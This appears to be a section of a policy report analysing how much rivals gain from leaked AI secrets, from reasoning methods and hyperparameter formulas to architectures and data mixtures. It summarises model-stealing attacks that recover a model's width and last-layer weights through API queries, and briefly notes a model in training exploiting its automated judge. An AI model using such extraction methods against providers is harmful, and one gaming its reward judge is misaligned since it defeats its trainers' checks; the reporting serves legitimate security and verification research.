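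On the public evidence, the announcement of o1 most likely sped up work that rivals had already started, so OpenAI's lead over each rival shrank only by the time the announcement saved that rival.

### Negative results

A rival also gains from learning that an approach fails, because it can skip the attempt. Guo and colleagues report two such failures from R1's early development. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct. Labelling steps by hand would not scale, and the model in training learned to exploit an automatic judge. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, the technique AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. Text has far more possible continuations at each point than a board game has moves. When DeepSeek limited how far each branch could extend,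 the search could get stuck on mediocre answers, and the model meant to guide the search proved hard to train.

Learning that one method fails usually saves a rival less than learning that one works. In the search model, a rival with 16 equally likely approaches, each costing $1 million to test, would spend about $8 million on average. A leak that names the working approach cuts this to at most $1 million, while a leak that rules out one of the others at random saves only about $500,000. News of a failure is worth more when it concerns the approach that everybody would try first. Process rewards and tree search were both obvious candidates in 2024, so a rival who heard in time that DeepSeek had failed with them could have saved months of work on each.

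Negative results are also less reliable, because one success proves that a method can work, while a failure may only mean that the team made a mistake or used the wrong model. DeepSeek warns that its two failures do not show that either approach cannot produce a good reasoning model. Its own experiments support the warning, since the first 7-billion-parameter model it tried did not improve, but Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model of about the same size, did. A rival who had overheard only that models of this size don't respond to the training would have given up on a method that works.

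Failures can stay secret much longer than successes, because customers never see an abandoned training run. But an inspector who has to account for all of a developer's compute must also account for the failed runs, and the resulting records could be a list of what not to try.

### How the fact gets out

Products often reveal that a method works, without any leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, and contrast it with a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious trace. Anyone who tried o1-preview could see that it paused before answering and then did better at mathematics. OpenAI also billed developers for the hidden reasoning, as Willison notes, so they could tell how much of it there was without seeing it.

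However, a product does not always reveal the method behind it. If OpenAI had released o1 without explaining it, rivals might have wondered whether it searched through a tree of possible steps, generated many answers and picked the best, or reasoned in a single pass after reinforcement learning. OpenAI chose to say which method it used. If rivals had considered four methods equally likely, that disclosure gave them another two bits of information.

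Job advertisements can also leak the fact that a method works. A developer that suddenly recruits a dozen engineers to build automatic checkers for mathematical answers shows its rivals where it expects progress. This is weaker evidence than a product, since companies also hire for projects that fail, but it may appear a year before anything is released.

An inspector's question can give information to both sides. If a verifier asks what share of a training run went to reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the answer shows how much the prover relies on the method. The prover may also infer from the question that the verifier's government, or a company advising it, considers the method important. If the verifier fixes one list of questions before the inspection starts and gives it to every prover, the questions reveal nothing the verifier has learned since, although the answers can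 still reveal the prover's secrets.

A company cannot keep secret that a product works once it ships, because customers need to see what they are paying for. After releasing o1 in September 2024, OpenAI could still hide the model's raw reasoning and training data, but it could have kept the existence of a working reasoning model secret only by delaying the release. A leakage limit can therefore protect this kind of fact only while the model that demonstrates it stays inside the company.

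## Training recipes and hyperparameters: short results of expensive experiments

A rival who knows that a method works still has to choose its settings, usually by training many models and keeping the best. The chosen settings can be very short to write down compared with the work of finding them. Companies rarely disclose how much computing these searches take, but two published studies give both the computing time and the result.

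### Two lines from 3,700 models

In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates to its weights) for language models. The team, mostly at the Chinese company StepFun, trained 3,700 models from scratch, which took nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. They put the cost at over $1 million. It would be about $2 million at $2 an hour, the rental price behind DeepSeek's figures for R1.

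The team tried many combinations of the two settings on models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, then fitted a formula to the best ones. It calls the result Step Law:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the batch size is in tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues did not use this case to fit the formula, and they trained 120 models to check it. The formula's settings gave a loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) within 0.09% of the lowest they found.

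Typed out compactly, Step Law takes 40 characters, or 320 bits. A rival who already expects a formula of this shape needs only the five constants, whose 14 digits carry about 47 bits. However, the constants are correct only under certain conditions, which might take another 200 characters to state. In the experiments, the learning rate rose over the first 2,000 updates and then fell to a fixed final value of 0.00001. When the team let it fall only to a tenth of its peak, the best peak learning rate was lower.

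### Ten bits from 400,000 GPU-hours

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made a similar study of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that produced o1 and R1. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, mostly comparing ways to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They describe each run by a curve:

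R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of unseen problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches, M is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B is how steeply R rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run accurately predicted the next 50,000.

The practical result is a recipe called ScaleRL, which combines only existing techniques. The choices are between two ways of coordinating the chips that write answers with the chips that train the model, two ways of stopping overlong answers, three loss functions, three ways of averaging the loss and three ways of scaling the rewards. There are also three yes-or-no choices, one about numerical precision and two about filters that drop uninformative problems, which makes 864 combinations. A rival who knew the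 options and considered them equally likely could therefore learn the selection, apart from a few numerical settings, from ten bits. Someone who didn't know the options would need about 200 characters.

The table divides each study's cost by the length of its result. It prices all chips at $2 an hour, which is probably too low for the GB200.

| Result | What leaks | Length | Cost per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
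| Step Law | Formula with its conditions | about 1,900 bits | $1,000 |
| Step Law | Formula alone | 320 bits | $6,000 |
| Step Law | Five constants | 47 bits | $43,000 |
| ScaleRL | Description of every choice | about 1,600 bits | $500 |
| ScaleRL | Selection from known options | 10 bits | $80,000 |

The cost per bit depends heavily on what the rival already knows, since an expert needs fewer bits to learn the same result. It is also an average, and the ten bits of ScaleRL are not equally useful. Khatri and colleagues consider the most important choices to be how the chips are coordinated, the loss function and the numerical precision. The chips that generate answers round numbers slightly differently from the chips that train the model, which disturbs the training. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

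That one bit looks extremely valuable, but its value depends on the rest of the recipe. The researchers also started from the full recipe and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these runs reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it hurt a larger one. A tip about precision would therefore help most if the rival used an older loss function that is more sensitive to rounding errors.

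A rival could not easily have found the same selection with small tests, because some methods that lead at small scale fall behind at large scale. Khatri and colleagues found this with small batches. Testing all 864 combinations at 16,000 GPU-hours each would take almost 14 million GPU-hours. The researchers avoided this by varying one choice at a time and extrapolating the curves, and a rival could do the same.

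### Amodei's $100 million secrets

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He gave no example and did not say whether the $100 million was the cost of finding such a secret or its value to a thief. He is well placed to know, but he was asking the US government to help protect AI companies from industrial espionage, and his own company would benefit.

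If he meant the cost of discovery, such a secret would cost 50 times as much to find as Step Law did. On the other reading, it need not have been expensive to find. A technique that halves the compute for a $200 million training run saves $100 million, even if an engineer found it in an afternoon. The same technique would save only $1 million on a $2 million run, so its value grows with the rival's budget. Costs per bit like those in the table can therefore greatly understate what a rival gains.

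### The kilobyte in the AI 2027 forecast

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, proposes a measure of how well a company protects its algorithmic secrets. The measure is based on the most useful 10 kilobytes of plain text from all the sensitive information the company learned in the past month. A company counts as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of leaking no more than 1 of those kilobytes to such an attacker.

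Dean compares this kilobyte with 2 terabytes a month for stealing model weights, and writes that secrets need around a million times less bandwidth. The correct ratio is two billion, because 2 terabytes is 2 billion kilobytes. Sending 2 terabytes over a month takes a steady 6 million bits a second, while sending a kilobyte takes one bit about every five minutes. A thief may not need a network at all, since Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees at the leading US companies have fairly broad access to such insights and can probably reproduce them from memory.

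The measure sensibly ranks facts by usefulness, since a strategic sender would also pick the most useful facts first. But Dean doesn't derive the 1-kilobyte threshold from any estimate of damage, and it is loose for results this short. A kilobyte could hold Step Law 25 times, so a company could meet the standard every month and still lose its best discovery each time.

### Why a single setting is usually worth little

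A rival can often get close to the best settings without stealing anything, partly because loss changes slowly near them, so an approximate value is nearly as good. In their test with 1 billion parameters, Li and colleagues also tried settings recommended by older public formulas. The loss was 0.95% above the best with OpenAI's 2020 formula, 0.93% with DeepSeek's 2024 formula and 0.37% with a 2024 formula by Porian and colleagues.

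These small percentages matter because lowering the loss even slightly takes a lot of compute. If loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05, roughly what OpenAI estimated in 2020, then making up for an excess of 0.95% takes 21% more compute, an excess of 0.37% takes 8%, and Step Law's 0.09% takes 2%. On a $100 million run, a rival using the 2020 formula would have to spend about $21 million more to make up the difference, but could avoid most of that expense by reading a newer paper.

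Developers can also find good settings for a large model by tuning a small one. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes how researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and carried the settings over to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning cost only 7% as much as the main training run. The method rescales the model's starting weights and learning rates so that the best settings stay the same as the model gets wider. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports only a small penalty when a model with 483 million parameters used the learning rate that was best for one with 58 million.

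Carrying settings over to longer training runs is less reliable. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the learning rate that was best for 2.1 billion tokens was still best for 16.8 billion with most training algorithms. But *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer* reports that the best rate changed with longer training when the batch size stayed fixed. Large developers train on trillions of tokens, and searching directly at 10 trillion is too expensive even with small models, according to *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), which instead finds the best rates in short runs and extrapolates.

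*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) measures how much compute a badly extrapolated learning rate wastes. Its rule, HyperP, lowers the learning rate as the model gets deeper and the training longer. With HyperP, a single search on a model with 208 million parameters found the right starting value for all the larger models tested. Without it, the same training algorithm did worse as models grew, and at the largest budget it was 0.70 times as efficient as a strong baseline. With HyperP, it was 1.58 times as efficient. The rule fits on a line or two, but a rival who copied the small model's learning rate without it would need about 2.3 times as much compute for the same result.

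A careful rival would lose much less. When the researchers left out the rule's correction for depth but searched for the best learning rate again at each model size, the best losses were about the same. The correction mainly saves searching, and the search can be short. Five trial learning rates were enough to estimate the best rate to within about 4% and the lowest loss to within 0.04%. A poor learning rate does more harm in larger models, though. Raising the rate from its best value to 0.02 increased the loss by 0.9% in a model with 8 layers, but by 4.5% in one with 20.

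A rival who steals a secret formula gains only its improvement over the best public one. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) adds another public formula that, like Step Law, predicts the best learning rate from the size of the model and the amount of data. A developer's private formula may well be more accurate for its own models.

### Settings and new methods

A rival knows that every training run has a learning rate and roughly where the good values lie, so it can search for a secret setting. But it may not have thought of a new method, and then it has no candidates to test. For example, a search over learning rates would not have revealed that the last layer needed 32-bit numbers.

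One leaked bit about a method can help a rival more than the exact learning rate. A somewhat poor learning rate mostly wastes compute, so a rich rival can make up for it by spending more. But extra compute may not make up for a missing method. In the ScaleRL experiments, the version without the precision fix had a ceiling of 52%, and on the fitted curve no amount of extra compute would have brought it to the 61% ceiling of the version with the fix.

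However, claims about new methods are often exaggerated. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) retested optimizers, the algorithms that decide how each update changes the weights. Developers had claimed that several new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully, the fastest were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Some of the claimed advantage had come from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. If a spy reported that a competitor's optimizer doubled its training speed, the real gain might be only 10%.

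By contrast, HyperP's advantage over its baseline grew with scale. The comparison tested a method together with a rule for setting its learning rate, and the gain disappeared without the rule. So for some methods, a rival needs both the idea and the right settings to benefit.

### The tacit-knowledge objection

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued, partly from interviews with American weapons designers, that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. If AI training is similar, a thief who obtains a recipe still lacks much of what made it work. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet it took about four years to get from the start of its full-scale programme in 1945 to its first test, compared with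 about three for the United States. Soviet scientists also had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the equivalent obstacle in AI is the compute a thief needs to use a recipe. Short results also lose their context easily. In Li and colleagues' Step Law, the best learning rate rises with the amount of training data, while in HyperP it falls. At least part of the difference is that the Step Law experiments let the batch size grow with the data, which allows higher learning rates, while the HyperP experiments kept it at 2 million tokens. A rival who overheard only that more data calls for a higher learning rate could easily make their model worse.

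*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how the formula fails outside its range. The researchers applied Step Law to models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters, at least 30 times smaller than those it came from. It typically recommended a learning rate four times too high, and in the first round of tests the median loss was 3.6% above the best. A formula of the same shape still fitted, but with different constants. Size may not explain the whole error, because the researchers also changed the data and the tokenizer. They ran each configuration only once.

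The same experiment is also evidence against the objection. Six outsiders at a Russian university applied another team's formula, noticed that it failed, and found that dividing the learning rate by four roughly corrected it. They used small models and modest rented chips. However, they had the whole paper, including its definitions and conditions, not just two overheard lines.

The rivals who matter most to an agreement already have plenty of practice training models. DeepSeek and Moonshot matched o1 about four months after its announcement, without a published recipe. Tacit skill also matters less in software than in weapons manufacture, because a thief who obtains working training code can run it, but one who obtains a blueprint still needs a skilled machinist. Companies can also hire people who have the skill. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on security at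 AI laboratories, warns that a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to someone who knows all the secrets.

Aschenbrenner also reports that several people at trading firms believed they could destroy almost all of their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. The competitor would already have the skill to use what it heard, as would another leading AI laboratory. But an AI laboratory would lose less than a trading firm, because a training technique keeps working after others copy it and its inventor loses only the lead, whereas a copied trading strategy stops earning money.

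The essay also partly supports the objection. Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key implementation details of a breakthrough, even if many more need the basic idea. If so, a casual leak is more likely to reveal the idea than the details. The idea may be enough for an experienced rival, but a newcomer would probably need the code and someone who has used it.

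### How long a recipe stays ahead

A training secret also loses value as rivals improve their own methods. Suppose a secret makes its owner's training m times as efficient, and a rival who lacks it becomes g times as efficient each year through its own work. After t years the rival's efficiency has grown by a factor of g^t. It catches up with the level the secret gave its owner when g^t = m, which happens after

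t = ln m / ln g years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates g. It uses 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then estimates from three generations of Meta's Llama models how much capability rises with compute alone, and attributes the rest of frontier progress to better methods and data. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a secret that doubles efficiency gives a lead of ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.39 years, or less than five months.

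The table repeats the calculation for other rates of progress and for secrets of different strengths.

| Rival's yearly gain (g) | Basis for the rate | Lead from a 10% gain (m = 1.1) | Lead from a doubling (m = 2) | Lead from a tenfold gain (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Estimate for 2012–2023 in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 1 month | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 4 | Amodei's figure for falling costs, March 2025 | 25 days | 6 months | 20 months |
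| 6 | Central estimate by Ho and colleagues | 19 days | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 9 | Their estimate from the models with the most efficient methods | 16 days | 3.8 months | 13 months |

These leads are uncertain because g is uncertain. The separate Llama generations give central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and Ho and colleagues report a range from 1 to 50. The lead from a doubling lasts about two months if g is 50, while the rival never catches up if g is 1.

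The formula also assumes that the rival starts equal to the owner in everything except the secret and keeps pace with the frontier without help. Ho and colleagues measured progress across the industry, where companies learn from one another's papers, products and former employees. A rival without those sources would probably improve more slowly. If it only doubled its efficiency each year, it would need a full year to make up for lacking a secret that doubles efficiency.

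The secret remains valuable after the rival catches up, because the owner has kept improving too. If the secret can be combined with the rival's new methods, learning it after five months would still halve the compute the rival needs. It stops being useful only when the rival discovers it independently or adopts something that replaces it. A leakage limit that expired after 4.6 months could therefore end while the secret was still worth stealing.

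A hyperparameter can go out of date much faster than this if developers change the method it belongs to. Wen and colleagues found that the best settings for one optimizer may be poor for another. A secret learning-rate formula for AdamW would be of little use to a rival that had just switched to a different optimizer.

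## Architecture: what outsiders have inferred from public model interfaces

Some architectural secrets are dimensions, such as a model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it), its depth (how many layers it has) and its parameter count. Others are design ideas, such as sending each token to only a few of a layer's many sub-networks. Outsiders have measured dimensions just by using public models, but the best-known design idea to leak, the one behind GPT-4, got out because people talked about it.

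### How outputs reveal the width

Customers use a company's model through an application programming interface (API), which takes in text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of candidate tokens. To choose a token, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, which often contains 100,000 or more. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width.

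In a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens, each prompt produces a list of five scores. Once two prompts have produced lists that aren't multiples of each other, every later list is a mixture of those two, such as three times the first minus half the second. An outsider can find a real model's width by collecting lists until each new one is a mixture of earlier ones, then counting the independent lists. Rounding makes this count inexact, so researchers rank the independent components by strength and look for a sudden drop.

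No major API returned scores for every token, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The attack raised the scores of four tokens at a time, by enough to put them in the top five with the token that was normally most likely, and calculated their original scores by comparison with it. The number of prompts must be slightly larger than the model's width, and so must the number of tokens scored for each prompt. At four tokens per query, a width of 2,048 requires at least a million queries.

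Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) described the same weakness at about the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and tested a later version of GPT-3.5.

| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Carlini and colleagues |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Carlini and colleagues |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Carlini and colleagues |
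| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Exact, but withheld | $200 | Carlini and colleagues |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Exact, but withheld | $800 | Carlini and colleagues |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | About 4,096 | Under $1,000 | Finlayson and colleagues |

OpenAI had given Carlini's team permission and confirmed that all five of its widths were correct. The sixth width is less certain. Finlayson and colleagues saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650, and guessed 4,096 because widths are traditionally powers of two and because about 500 corrupted outputs would explain the excess. The first reason is weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and Meta's LLaMA models include widths of 5,120 and 6,656.

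### What outsiders can still measure

Carlini's team warned the affected companies in December 2023, according to its 2024 blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited queries that adjusted scores and asked for probabilities in the same request, which made the attack much more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never let customers adjust scores, so its models were not exposed to the attack.

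*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial APIs now reveal at most the probability of the token the model picks. Its attack, NightVision, works under that restriction. It sends prompts made of unlikely mixtures of scripts, emoji and Braille, which spread the model's probabilities over a wide range of tokens. It repeats each prompt up to a million times and keeps only the tokens that appear under every prompt it retains. This produces a complete table of scores, smaller than Carlini's, from which the attacker can again count the independent lists.

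The researchers ran NightVision on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average, but they were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. The worst errors, between 49% and 64%, were for dense models (which use all their weights for every token), possibly because the researchers collected too few samples.

NightVision estimates depth from the time a model takes to start answering. For very long prompts, that time grows roughly in proportion to depth × width × the square of the prompt's length. The researchers fitted the constant of proportionality on models of known depth, solved for the unknown depth, and calculated the parameter count from it. For models above 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were each off by about 53% on average when the researchers supplied the true width. When they used NightVision's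 own estimate of the width, on a slightly different set of models, the average error was about 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count.

The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as a version of Carlini's attack that uses only the top token's probability. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, and the provider would probably notice so much Braille text from one customer. Ellis and colleagues did not test any commercial API or any model wider than 4,096. The timing method also requires knowing roughly what hardware and software the provider uses.

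*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a closed model's size using only the text its API returns. Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, reasons that a model can't work out an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened, and has to store it. Earlier research suggests that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge per parameter. Li put 1,400 factual questions to 93 open models of known size and found that scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li then used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

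Even that wide range may be too narrow. Li's first version estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to the paper, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to 1.5 trillion. In reply, Li tried twelve combinations of scoring rules and reference models, which gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. The revised paper drops the ambiguous questions and the penalty for wrong answers, but above a trillion parameters it still relies on only two open models. The method also underestimates models that often decline to answer. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, about a fifth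 of the estimate for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop to refusals.

### What the dimensions are worth

A width that is a multiple of 128 and no greater than 16,384 has 128 possible values, so it contains at most 7 bits of information. If NightVision's error never exceeded its 23% average, an estimate of 4,096 would leave about 15 candidates, and the 400 billion tokens would have yielded about 3 bits.

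A depth of up to 128 layers adds at most another 7 bits, and in a dense model the size largely follows from the other two. With the proportions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the formula that Ellis and colleagues use comes to

parameters ≈ 13 × depth × width² + 2 × vocabulary × width.

A model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has 8.0 billion parameters. Fourteen bits are therefore enough to reveal all three dimensions to someone who knows the general design.

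Those bits do little for a rival designing a model, because the dimensions of open models are public and the rival can copy a combination that works. The copy need not be close. OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling found that a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. A 3% difference in loss takes a lot of compute to make up, but few engineers would choose a shape that extreme. Finlayson and colleagues say that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. They were arguing that providers had no need to restrict their APIs, but the published widths support their claim.

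A model's dimensions may be more useful as evidence of a rival's costs. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. A competitor serving a 70-billion-parameter model of similar quality would have learned that a tenth of the computation could be enough. Like the news that o1's method worked, this would tell a competitor that something is possible, but the inference rests on a guessed width and a rule of thumb.

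The providers evidently saw some value in keeping their models' widths secret. OpenAI let Carlini's team publish the widths of three retired models but asked it to withhold those of the two GPT-3.5 models. Such a request takes almost no effort, so it shows only that OpenAI placed some value on the secret. Restricting the API was a bigger sacrifice, since customers used the adjustable scores to control what the model wrote. But the same attack also recovered the weights of a model's last layer, up to an unknown transformation, and complete scores make it easier to train an imitation. Google and OpenAI would therefore have had reason to restrict their APIs even if they didn't care who knew the widths.

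### The reports that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model splits parts of each layer into several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore hold many weights while using only a fraction of them at a time.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no details of its architecture or size, citing competition and safety. In June, the programmer George Hotz discussed rumours about the design on the podcast Latent Space. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), he described eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Three weeks later, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) behind a paywall, and its details soon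 leaked. The architecture, as The Decoder summarises it, can be written in 80 characters: GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which processed any given token.

The two accounts agree on the total and the general design but not on the number of experts. Hotz also said that GPT-4 produced its output in 16 iterations. The number 16 therefore appears in both accounts but refers to different things, and someone may have garbled it in the retelling. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the software library PyTorch, replied to Hotz, "i might have heard the same", and added that people were passing such information around. His reply is better evidence that the rumour was circulating than that it was true, because both men could have heard it from the same source.

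OpenAI made no statement at the time. In a March 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, referred to a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters, which many took to be GPT-4 (Windows Report, *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4*, 2024). Nvidia supplied OpenAI's chips and could have known the figure, but it could also have taken it from the press. The general design and the rough total are probably right, but the number of experts is less certain.

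Very little of this technology was new. The idea of combining experts was about 30 years old, and Google had described a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, the Switch Transformer, in 2021. The news was that the leading commercial model used one. Patel and Wong wrote that they could easily name 50 companies training dense models, so the industry had not settled on a design. The choice mattered because a chip has to read every weight it uses from memory for each new token. Patel and Wong calculated that even eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not run a dense model with a trillion parameters fast enough to keep up with a quick reader. With two of 16 experts active, the chips read only an eighth of the expert weights. A laboratory that had given this design a 25% chance of being the right one for its next large model gained up to 2 bits of information from the reports, and perhaps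 avoided building a dense model that was too expensive to serve.

Patel and Wong called GPT-4's design "replicable" and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match the model soon. Many later models were mixtures of experts, but it is hard to trace any of them to the leak. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. The number eight matches Hotz's account and the timing fits, but Google had published models that used two experts per token well before GPT-4. The news may also have spread before June. Seven weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, SemiAnalysis's *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) discussed which techniques the model would use.

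Outsiders might now be able to detect a mixture of experts. Li found that the factual knowledge of such models follows their total parameter count more closely than the number active for each token, while speed and price depend mostly on the active number. A model that has the factual knowledge of a trillion-parameter model but the speed of a 50-billion-parameter one is therefore probably sparse. The signal is weak, though, since according to the replication, Li's original size estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 when size meant total parameters and 1.7 when it meant active ones.

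### DeepSeek's published designs

DeepSeek publishes the kind of detail that OpenAI withheld. The company's report on DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, lists 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, 61 layers and a width of 7,168. In most layers, the router sends each token to eight of 256 small experts, and one more expert processes every token.

The report also explains how DeepSeek keeps the experts evenly busy. If a router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek gives each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. The bonus falls a little whenever the expert has received too many tokens and rises when it has received too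 few. An engineer could explain the rule in two sentences, or about 200 bytes, and nobody could have inferred it from the model's outputs.

Open publication makes influence much easier to trace. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, says that the model's architecture is similar to DeepSeek-V3's. K2 has the same width and also uses eight experts for each token, but from a larger pool of 384. Moonshot therefore used DeepSeek's design ideas and at least one of its dimensions.

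A company trying to catch up has less of a lead to lose by publishing, and may gain more in reputation and recruits. DeepSeek's openness therefore doesn't show that such ideas are worthless to their owners.

### Which architectural facts are valuable

A short architectural fact is valuable if a rival could not easily have chosen something nearly as good without it. Width, depth and parameter count are not valuable to a competent developer, who can find plenty of good combinations in published models. A new way to balance experts is valuable until somebody publishes it or finds it independently. The fact that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts had intermediate value. The technique was public, but a rival still had to decide whether to risk a large training run on it.

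Some settings are valuable only to a rival who knows what they are for. One is the numerical precision of a model's last layer, which the ScaleRL recipe sets at 32 bits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that 20 probabilities from a single API call reveal which of four number formats a model uses for its scores, or 2 bits of information. The paper reports 32-bit numbers in GPT-4 and a 16-bit format in GPT-4o. A rival already struggling with rounding errors in reinforcement learning could use such a clue immediately.

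An inspection could expose more than an API does. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server as a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. A verifier's equipment might be just as close to the model. Most provers would lose little if those sizes leaked. Re-running part of the training would be riskier, because the code contains the design ideas.

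## Data mixtures: proportions, sources and the data itself

Re-running part of a training run requires some of the training data as well as the code. A developer's secrets about its data are of three kinds, which differ greatly in length. From shortest to longest, they are the proportions of each kind of text used in training, the list of sources with the rules for filtering documents, and the data itself.

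Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the models' data mixture as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. There are 176,851 ways to divide 100 percentage points among four categories, so this mixture carries at most about 17 bits of information. A rival who already expected 40 to 60% general knowledge and 10 to 20% code would have only 8,316 mixtures left to consider, or about 13 bits.

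The largest Llama 3 model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text at about four bytes a token. Information about the sources varies the most in size, from a filtering rule that can fit in a sentence to a list of a million websites, which takes up 15 megabytes at 15 bytes each.

### What good proportions are worth

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) reported a large gain from changing the proportions of The Pile, a public collection of 22 kinds of text. They trained a small reference model, then a second model of 280 million parameters that gave extra weight to the kinds of text on which it lagged furthest behind the reference. The resulting proportions raised the share of ordinary web pages from 11% to 61%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them needed 2.6 times fewer steps to match one trained on The Pile's default proportions, and ended up 6.5 percentage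 points more accurate on average.

On a $100 million training run, that saving would be worth about $60 million. But the default proportions were a weak baseline, and a leading laboratory would not have used them for an expensive model. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Aioli* that no existing method, including DoReMi, consistently beat giving every kind of text equal weight, which requires no secret information.

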